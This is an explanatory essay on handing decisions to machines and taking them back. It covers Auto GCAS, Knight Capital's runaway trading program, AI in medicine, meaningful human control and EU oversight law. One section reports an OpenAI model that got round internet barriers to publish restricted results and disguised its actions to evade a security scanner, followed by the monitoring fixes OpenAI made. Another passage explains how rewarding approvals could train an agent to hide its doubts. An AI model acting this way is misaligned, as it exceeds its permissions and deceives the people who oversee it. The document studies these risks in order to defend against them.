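People had made the important decisions years earlier, when the designers gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an effort to build open-source versions, explains why preventing collisions comes last. The system switches itself off if it cannot confirm that its sensors are right, because otherwise it might fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. And if it pulls up when there is no danger, pilots will turn it off and lose the protection.

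Testing ended in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, that record alone is consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 560, even if every recovery was independent and resembled a real emergency. Auto GCAS acts when the pilot is otherwise about to crash, so even at that rate it would save the pilot in 559 of every 560 recoveries. The same rate would be alarming in a system that people depended on every minute. For Auto GCAS, needless or harmful manoeuvres in ordinary flight are the greater danger, which is another reason for the order of the requirements.

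The system entered service in 2014. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that an executive repeated that count when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin has an interest in the number as the system's maker, but the Air Force also told Popular Science that the system had saved two pilots who blacked out over Nevada in 2020. The Air Force had once predicted that it would save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to install it on two more types of aircraft.

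Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic system for avoiding ground collisions, does not prevent every crash. In May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Issue, Poor Weather Led to Fiery F-16 Crash in S. Korea* (2024), the fault disabled Auto GCAS, the navigation system and part of the pilot's main display. The backup instrument also gave wrong readings. In thick cloud the pilot could not tell which way was up, and he ejected safely at 710 feet before the aircraft crashed.

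### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges without anyone approving them. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what went wrong.

SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to track when it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the signal that had once switched the old function on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked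 the work.

On 1 August 2012, the events ran as follows:

- **8:01 a.m.** An internal system began sending e-mails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before trading opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- **9:30 a.m.** The market opened. On the eighth server, the signal woke Power Peg, which had lost its counter and so kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account.
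- **The next 45 minutes.** Technicians searched for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That left the old function active on those servers too, and made the problem worse.

SMARS made about four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight had not meant to buy about $3.5 billion of the shares it ended up holding, or to sell about $3.15 billion of the shares it had sold. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The following July its parent company merged with another firm, and in October Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. SEC (2013) called the case the agency's first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

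People had several chances to prevent this. A second technician could have found the missed server. Someone who read the e-mails would have had almost an hour and a half to investigate. After the market opened, staff could have disconnected SMARS without knowing what was wrong with it. If the losses grew evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have saved about $410 million. But Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it, and its technicians tried to repair the program while it ran.

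The account where the positions first appeared had the tightest limit, $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. No person could have enforced it either, because the firm built up positions of nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so SMARS would have passed the limit in less than a second. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

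Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used test data by mistake. It fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Auditing a decision left to a machine is much less useful if people fix only the error they happen to find.

### What separates the two cases

Auto GCAS and SMARS both acted too quickly for anyone to approve what they did. Auto GCAS met four conditions that SMARS did not, and these explain most of the difference in outcome. The table also applies the conditions to an agent that deletes folders without asking.

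| Condition | Auto GCAS | SMARS | Agent that deletes folders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Acts only when a crash is imminent | Could trade any number of shares in many stocks | As wide as the agent's permissions |
| Known safe action | Roll upright and climb | Send no more orders, but nothing triggered this | Leave the folder alone |
| Bounded loss | A brief manoeuvre, then the pilot takes over | No working limit on the firm's total position | Small with a recycle bin, possibly permanent without one |
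| Working stop | The pilot can override, and the system switches off if unsure | No automatic halt and no rule for disconnecting | Works between commands, but not during one |

Bounded loss and a working stop are closely related. For a fault that does harm at a steady rate,

total loss ≈ loss per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop).

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. Its staff noticed the positions almost at once, so they spent nearly all of the 45 minutes trying to stop the system. Better monitoring screens would have saved little unless someone also had the authority to shut the system down and a simple rule for when to do it. An automatic halt at a fixed loss, like a market circuit breaker, removes the delays in both noticing the problem and stopping it.

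The formula does not help with a single disastrous act, such as erasing a customer database, because the whole loss comes at once. To prevent such an act, people have to limit what the machine can do, for example by withholding the database password so that an agent cannot erase the data however badly it reasons.

Both programs also followed written rules, unlike a language model. An organisation that leaves decisions to a language model should therefore rely more on limits outside the model and less on predictions of how it will behave within them. The deletion agent could meet all four conditions if the developer confined it to one folder with a recycle bin. An agent with full access to a company's live servers would meet almost none of them, even if it made fewer mistakes.

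### Does stopping leave things safe?

The simplest way to take a decision back is to stop the system. Whether that is wise depends on what happens next.

| What stops | What follows | What people need to have ready |
|---|---|---|
| An agent about to delete a folder | The folder stays | Usually nothing |
| A program that makes payments | The money stays where it is, and someone waits | A way to make the urgent payments by hand |
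| A trading program | No new trades, but the firm keeps its existing positions | Someone who can sell or hedge them |
| A ventilator | The patient may suffer brain damage within minutes | Another ventilator, or a hand-operated bag and someone to squeeze it |

A halted payment can usually be put right later, though a late wage can still leave someone unable to pay the rent. But if software that adjusts a ventilator starts giving bad settings, staff need to switch to a fixed setting or take over by hand, because following an instruction to "switch it off if in doubt" could kill the patient.

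The trading program shows that stopping a machine doesn't undo what it has already done. After SMARS sent its last order, Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and the final loss depended on what they were worth when it got rid of them. A stop button makes people safe only if the machine leaves things in a safe state.

Engineers can sometimes create a safe default where none exists. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but it can climb high enough to give the pilot time to recover. The FAA VAIL Project explains that fighters have enough thrust for a straight climb to work, while slower aircraft climb poorly but turn well, so their systems must choose whether to climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right. Having to choose gives the system another way to make a mistake.

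### OpenAI pauses one of its own models

In 2026, OpenAI stopped a system whose default was safe. The system was a model built to work on its own for very long periods, and it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when some of the company's staff began to use the model.

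This model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually gave up. In one case it got round the barriers meant to keep it off the internet and published a result that it had been told to share only inside the company. In another, it disguised what it was doing to get past a security scanner, and openly told the user so. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. The company's existing controls also judged actions one at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but added up to something nobody would approve.

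OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes before restoring it:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, because its models had become worse at this as a task went on.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

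OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the account, but argued that the main problem remains because the model still tries to get round restrictions that obstruct its task, and OpenAI has mostly become better at catching it. He argued that more capable models would find gaps in the monitor's coverage. This criticism is not quite fair, since OpenAI did train the model to behave better, but it published no figure for how often the model still makes such attempts. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how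 much from the monitor. The replay was also small and repeated known failures, so it is weak evidence about new ones.

The pause was still a good use of withdrawal. OpenAI had kept the model to a limited group, so it could stop without cutting off customers, and stopping mainly slowed its own research. Withdrawing the same model after thousands of companies had come to depend on it would have been much harder. The safeguards also covered only the uses OpenAI applied them to. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitoring on the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face that same month.

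### Reserving a class of decisions for people

People can also decide in advance to exclude a machine from certain decisions, however good its record. A company might let only its engineers delete anything on its live servers, and some laws restrict fully automated decisions about individuals. With such a rule, people don't have to judge whether each case is dangerous. The rule is more reliable if the machine is unable to act than if it is only instructed not to, as OpenAI's experience suggests.

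The best-known example concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The next month, the United States adopted a policy in its annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents' joint statement is not a treaty and created no inspections or other means of checking that either side complies.

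Reserving this decision for people makes sense because a mistaken launch is irreversible, and no record of past cases could show that a machine would decide well. Not launching is also a safe default in most circumstances. But a state that fears an attack on its leaders and missiles might want an automatic response because it thinks it would lose the ability to respond at all if it didn't act in time. The longer its weapons and commanders can survive an attack, the safer it is for that state to wait.

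The statement also covers only the last step, which leaves both countries free to use AI to detect missiles, combine intelligence or recommend a response. If Petrov's warning in 1983 had come from a system that also explained persuasively why it could not be a false alarm, he would still have made the decision, but he might have found the warning harder to doubt. A leader with a few minutes and no independent source of information is relying on the machine, even if the machine cannot launch anything. To take such a decision back in substance, a government would also have to keep a source of warning that does not pass through the same AI system.

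### The cost of refusing a useful system

People can also refuse to act on a system's output, or not use the system at all. The developer who refuses a deletion loses a little disk space. In medicine, refusal may leave a disease undetected, and a large British trial shows how hard it can be to measure that harm.

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 general practices either to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. The device records heart sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then report whether they detect signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) or valve disease.

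After a year, practices with the AI stethoscope had found no more heart failure than practices without it (detection rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). One likely reason is that doctors seldom used it. They recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, or about one for every 55 patients. According to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026), 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently after 12 months. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, a member of the trial team said the device added extra steps and did not fit well with the practices' electronic records.

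A second analysis looked much more favourable. It compared patients whom doctors had examined with the device with similar patients in the other practices.

| Condition | Detection rate compared with similar patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 times as high | 1.28 to 4.26 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 times as high | 2.24 to 5.32 |
| Valve disease | 1.92 times as high | 1.09 to 3.40 |

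The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) why the figures do not establish that the device caused these differences, or that doctors who did not use it missed many treatable patients. The trial randomised practices, but doctors then chose which patients to examine with the device, and they would have chosen people they already suspected of having heart trouble. The researchers tried to match those patients with similar ones elsewhere, but they could obtain linked records for only about half of them, and matching cannot remove differences that the records do not show.

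The randomised result also sets a rough limit on the benefit. Suppose the patients examined with the device would normally have accounted for 5% of all heart failure diagnoses in their practices. Doubling detection among them would have raised the total by 5%, but the upper end of the trial's confidence interval is a rise of only 2%. So either the device did not double detection among these patients, or they accounted for less than 5% of diagnoses.

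A blood test or scan showed that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it. Finding the remaining third earlier may justify these false alarms, but only if ordinary examination would have missed those patients.

The trial shows that people can take a decision back from a machine without anyone having decided to. The extra steps were a nuisance, so British doctors used the device less, and their practices learned little about what they were giving up. The trial doesn't show whether the doctors harmed their patients by neglecting the device or were right to neglect it. The earlier example, in which a health service misses 700 patients by rejecting a more accurate system, assumed that somebody had already measured how much more accurate the system was in actual use. An organisation that wants to know what it loses by refusing a system has to have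 people use it consistently in some randomly chosen cases and compare the results with the rest.

### Why taking a decision back gets harder

The British practices could drop the stethoscope easily because their doctors still had ordinary ones and knew how to use them. An organisation can't drop a machine as easily once it has cut the staff who used to do the work.

Suppose a benefits office has 50 caseworkers who each decide 20 claims a day, or 1,000 in all. It hands the decisions to an AI system and keeps five caseworkers to handle complaints. Later it discovers that the system is wrongly rejecting some claims, and switches it off. The five caseworkers can decide 100 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 900 a day. If the office needs six months, or about 125 working days, to hire and train 45 replacements, about 112,500 claims will be waiting by the time they start. A manager who foresees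 this has a strong reason to leave a faulty system running.

The people who remain may also have lost the ability to do the work. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports a warning that private pilots' declining skill at flying by hand can contribute to fatal crashes.

Equipment and procedures decay too. Knight's technicians went back to an earlier version of their software, which is usually a sensible response to a bad update. But the earlier version contained a function that nobody had tested for years, and restoring that version spread the fault. The F-16 in South Korea had a backup instrument, but the same electrical problem affected it. A fallback is dependable only if people use it occasionally and it does not fail for the same reason as the system it replaces.

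Keeping all 50 caseworkers would defeat the purpose of handing the decision to the system, but the office needs enough of them to decide the claims that cannot wait. If one claim in ten is urgent because somebody would otherwise lose their home, five caseworkers would be just enough to cover those, and the other claims would be late. The five would get out of practice if they only handled complaints, so the office could give them a few randomly chosen claims each week to decide before they see the system's answer. It could also use their decisions to audit the system.

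## What becomes of human agency and responsibility under each option?

Suppose the benefits office keeps five caseworkers to approve its AI system's recommendations, and one of them approves the rejection of a claim. The caseworker was free to decide otherwise, but may not have known why the system recommended rejection, or how to judge the claim without it. Human agency is people's ability to understand, make, contest and change the decisions that govern their affairs. It has several parts, and people can keep one while losing the others:

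- Formal authority: the rules allow the caseworker to overturn the recommendation.
- Understanding: the caseworker knows the reasons for it and can tell whether they are good ones.
- Competence: the caseworker could decide the claim properly without the system.
- Ability to contest: the claimant can learn the grounds for the rejection, dispute them and get the result changed.
- Responsibility: somebody answers for the decision, and had enough control over it for that to be fair.

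The table shows what each option tends to do to each part.

| | Relying | Slowing down | Ceding the decision | Taking it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Stays with the caseworker | Stays with the caseworker | Moves to whoever sets the system's limits | Returns to the caseworker at once |
| Understanding | Of the result, but often not the reasons | Improves if the caseworker has the evidence and can follow it | Of overall results at best | As good as the caseworker's own grasp of the claim |
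| Competence | Declines if caseworkers stop working claims out | Lasts if they form their own view | Declines, because nobody practises | Needed immediately, and may have gone |
| Ability to contest | Weak if the caseworker can only repeat the output | Stronger, because there is time to object first | Depends on an appeal to a person | Depends on the ordinary appeal process |
| Responsibility | Tends to fall on the caseworker | Shared with whoever sets the deadlines | Falls on those who chose and limited the system | Falls on the people who decide, including for delays |

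### Authority without the rest

Suppose the five caseworkers have to sign off on the system's decisions for all 1,000 claims a day. Each has 2.4 minutes per claim, a tenth of the time they took when they decided claims themselves. They cannot see the system's reasons, and after three years they have forgotten much of the benefit rules. If a claimant asks why the office rejected the claim, the caseworker can only read out what the screen says. The caseworker's name is on the rejection even if it was unlawful. Caseworkers still have full authority to approve or refuse claims, but they lack the time, information and knowledge to use it well.

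Something close to this happened at Australia's welfare agency between 2016 and 2019. Its automated scheme, Robodebt, compared people's reported earnings with their tax records and sent them debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS thinks these employees had the power and the understanding to override the system but lacked a reason to. The recipients also lost much of their ability to contest the notices, because they had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

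Understanding is just as ineffective without authority. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. But students protested, and within days of the A-level results the government replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers'. The protest could succeed partly because every student had a teacher's prediction to compare with the result. Someone whose claim is rejected by an AI system usually has no such independent assessment to compare with the decision.

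People who can correct a system also don't reliably do so. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

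### Control without a person in every case

In the debate over autonomous weapons, many people agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" but not on what the phrase meant. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will, on which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Their definition has two conditions:

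- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls an F-16 up before it hits the ground, arguably meets both even when the pilot is unconscious. It acts only when a crash is imminent, as intended by its designers, who knew what it could do. The benefits office may meet neither condition, although a person approves every claim. Suppose the system rejects people with gaps in their bank records, many of whom are eligible and have just left hospital. The system is then not responding to ineligibility,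 which is the office's reason for rejecting claims. The caseworker doesn't know this, and perhaps nobody else does either.

People can approve every case without having meaningful control, and they can keep meaningful control over a decision they have ceded. An organisation therefore cannot show that it is in control by counting its reviewers.

Tracking is hard to establish for an AI system with hidden reasoning, because the system can give the right answers in ordinary cases by responding to something that usually accompanies the right reason. The office can test for this without reading the reasoning. It could take 200 old claims, change only the fact that decides eligibility, and see whether the recommendation changes. It could then change facts that should make no difference, such as gaps in the bank records, and see whether the recommendation stays the same. These tests cover only the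 facts that someone thinks to change.

The definition also leaves open whose reasons count. A manager who wants to cut spending may be content with a system that rejects doubtful claims, while the claimants and the law require one that decides them correctly. A system can therefore track the manager's reasons perfectly and still treat claimants unjustly.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

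One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft they had only been monitoring. They stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots. In a passage the EDPS quotes, Elish says this kind of sudden handoff "detracts from, rather than enhances, human performance".

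The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car is less clear-cut, because the driver and the company each had some control over what happened. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one and done little to make sure the remaining one stayed alert. Bainbridge had warned decades earlier that people cannot keep up that kind of watch for long.

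A fair way to judge an operator's share of the blame is to compare them with other careful people in the same job. In Anthropic's test, about six in seven testers approved the dangerous command. It makes little sense to treat a developer's approval of a similar command at work, under similar conditions, as a personal failing. The employer decides how many prompts the developer must answer, and the company that made the agent decides what the prompts show, so both have more power than the developer to prevent the mistake.

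Philosophers have also worried about the opposite problem, a "responsibility gap" in which a machine does harm and nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. An organisation could create one by excusing its operators without holding anybody else responsible. Operators should still answer for what they could have done, such as reading the file or reporting that they had no time to. Managers should answer for the workload, and developers for faults they knew about and did not disclose. This division gives each group a reason to fix the part they control. If only operators are held responsible, managers have little reason to give them more time.

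### Do people lose the ability to decide unaided?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to spot growths. After that, whether a doctor used the system depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared the three months before the introduction with the three months after it.

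| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the AI system | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI system | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies performed without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth, after the doctors began using AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If exposure to AI caused the whole fall, then in about six of every 100 patients examined without it, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found.

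But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried, and the patients may have differed in ways the records did not show. The third row of the table suggests that such changes mattered. Randomised trials have generally found that these systems raise detection, yet the doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Busier doctors or healthier patients could explain this, but so could doctors who had become less careful generally.

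Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to the system pointing things out, and looked less hard when it was off. That would be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill. To find out, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it and see how long any difference lasts. The study does not prove that AI makes doctors worse, but it is a good reason for hospitals to track how well their doctors do unaided.

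### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent takes over the steps of a task, so the user gets less practice at gathering evidence and weighing alternatives.
2. The user's remaining job is mostly to approve things, and people handle routine decisions with quick judgements instead of careful ones.
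3. The user gradually loses track of what the agent is doing and why.
4. When something unusual happens, the user is badly prepared to step in.
5. If developers use approvals to train the next version, the user's lapses shape the system too.

The last step goes beyond Bainbridge's argument, because her industrial controllers did not learn from the operator. Suppose tired reviewers approve an agent's faulty plan 40% of the time when the agent includes its doubts and 70% of the time when it leaves them out. A developer who rewards approvals will unintentionally train the agent to leave out its doubts. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a way for a system to exploit the human part of its reward.

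They present this loop as a risk, not a measured effect. Much of their other evidence is indirect. They cite early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, but essay writers are not overseers, and a brain measurement does not show how well someone can catch an error. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude that users rated favourably even as their beliefs or actions drifted away from reality. This is good evidence that user ratings are a poor measure of whether a system serves its users.

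The evidence suggests that people who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it, and that people who approve many things in a row pay less attention. It is less clear that overseeing itself does lasting damage. The difference may not matter much for AI agents, because the person who oversees the agent has usually also stopped doing the task.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent acts. The second is that better explanations and logs may help. They reply that reviewers need attention and knowledge to use them, and are losing both. The third is that better-aligned systems might need less oversight. They reply that nobody has shown this will happen, and that developers who train systems on users' preferences depend on the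 same weakened judgement. This last reply is persuasive against training on approvals alone, but less so where developers can check results in other ways, such as with tests or proofs.

One proposal includes having people regularly do the task without AI, rotating them between jobs, and planting known errors to see whether they notice. Reviewers who miss the planted errors would get a break or more training. The proposal would also separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the output is approved. Its proponents admit that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance, which would give reviewers reason to refuse more prompts just to look vigilant.

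For the benefits office, half a day of unaided work each week would take up a tenth of each caseworker's time. At the old rate of 20 claims a day, each caseworker would decide ten claims a week alone. That is a small amount of time to give up for being able to take the decision back, but a manager who measures only the number of claims processed will see it as waste.

### Gradual disempowerment

What happens to one caseworker could also happen to whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to seize it. They reason that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI systems become cheaper and better substitutes for people, institutions that hand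 more work to them will outcompete those that do not. Each handover may be sensible, but the institutions gradually lose their practical reasons to respond to what people want.

People would keep their votes and legal rights during this process, just as the caseworker keeps the authority to approve. But AI systems might write the laws, run the agencies and produce most of the information voters rely on. The changes would reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence politics, and a government that no longer depends on taxes from wages would have less reason to resist that influence. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be irreversible and an existential catastrophe.

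States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Some depend little on taxing their citizens and have been able to ignore them. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the money. This suggests that economic dependence on citizens is not the only thing that makes governments responsive, and that it matters whether democratic institutions come before the oil revenue.

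Perhaps the strongest objection is that AI could also help people defend their interests. If systems do what their users want, each citizen could have a capable AI adviser that reads proposed laws, spots threats and helps organise a response. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such AI would not remove the pressure of competition. A company's AI might correctly advise it to replace its staff because its rivals are doing so. The companies would then be in the same position as the two competitors in the earlier example, who would both prefer to wait. But governments have often solved such problems with laws that bind everyone, so the reply holds only if people lose the ability to pass such laws before they see the need for them.

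Another objection is that democracies already support many people who produce little, such as pensioners and the severely ill. They do so out of conviction as well as self-interest. But pensioners vote in large numbers and most have relatives who work, so their treatment is not a good test of how a state would treat a population it did not need.

The argument also includes no rates or thresholds, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. It is more testable for a single institution, where researchers could measure how often people successfully appeal against a system's decisions and how many staff could still do the work if the system stopped. The manager of the benefits office, who could not switch the system off without a huge backlog, already has less freedom than the rules formally allow. The claim that such local dependence adds up to a permanent loss of control for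 everyone is much more speculative.

### When delegation gives people more control

Handing decisions to a machine can also increase people's agency. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. A pilot who had to approve every movement of an aircraft's control surfaces would have no more control over the journey and would probably crash.

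In 20 minutes, a developer can check 120 commands for ten seconds each or study two plans for ten minutes each. Plans are easier to judge than commands, so a developer who restricts the agent to a safe folder, lets it delete files there without approval, and uses the time to question its plan may have more control over the result than one who approves every command.

The people a decision affects can gain agency too. A claimant who doesn't understand a rejection letter could ask a language model to explain it, find the relevant rule and draft an appeal. The claimant would be relying on the model, which might get the rule wrong, but the appeal goes to someone who can check it. Without help, the claimant might not have appealed.

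Delegation has this effect only if people spend the time they save on larger choices. An employer may instead fill that time with more approvals. People also need knowledge to make those choices, and much of it comes from handling details. An experienced developer can judge a plan because they have seen similar plans fail. Mitchell and colleagues worry that newcomers who use agents from the start may never acquire the basic skills of the job. An office that delegates all its simple claims should expect the same problem with new caseworkers.

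### What European law requires

Two European laws deal with human oversight most directly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit and public benefits. It requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

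- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, also have duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover authority, understanding and competence, but neither requires the overseer to be able to do the whole job unaided.

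A coding agent that deletes folders would normally fall outside these rules. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) sort agents by what they do. They find that a recruitment agent triggers all the high-risk requirements, while a typical coding agent triggers mainly transparency duties.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

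The EU changed the timetable for the AI Act in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk rules had been due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | 25 May 2018 |
| Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, for listed uses such as recruitment, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
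| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems that are on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that begins using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the oversight rules as long as the system's design stays much the same. A public benefits office that begins using an AI system that month has until August 2030 to comply.

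Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR which, according to AK Europa, would make automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament had yet to agree on its own. For now, Article 22 applies unchanged.

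### The SCHUFA judgment

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only general information about its method and said the lender had made the decision.

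The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. This places the legal duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

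The case concerned two separate companies, but the reasoning also seems to fit a single office. If caseworkers spend 2.4 minutes on each recommendation and approve nearly all of them, the system is in effect making the decision. The court did not say how much influence is too much, so the office could still argue that its caseworkers' rare refusals show real judgement.

In February 2025 the court ruled in another credit case, about the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The office could do this even with a system whose reasoning nobody can read, by changing the facts of the claim and running the system again. But this shows only how the output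 depends on the facts, and the claimant still needs a person to judge whether it should depend on them in that way.

### Can someone who cannot verify the reasoning meet these duties?

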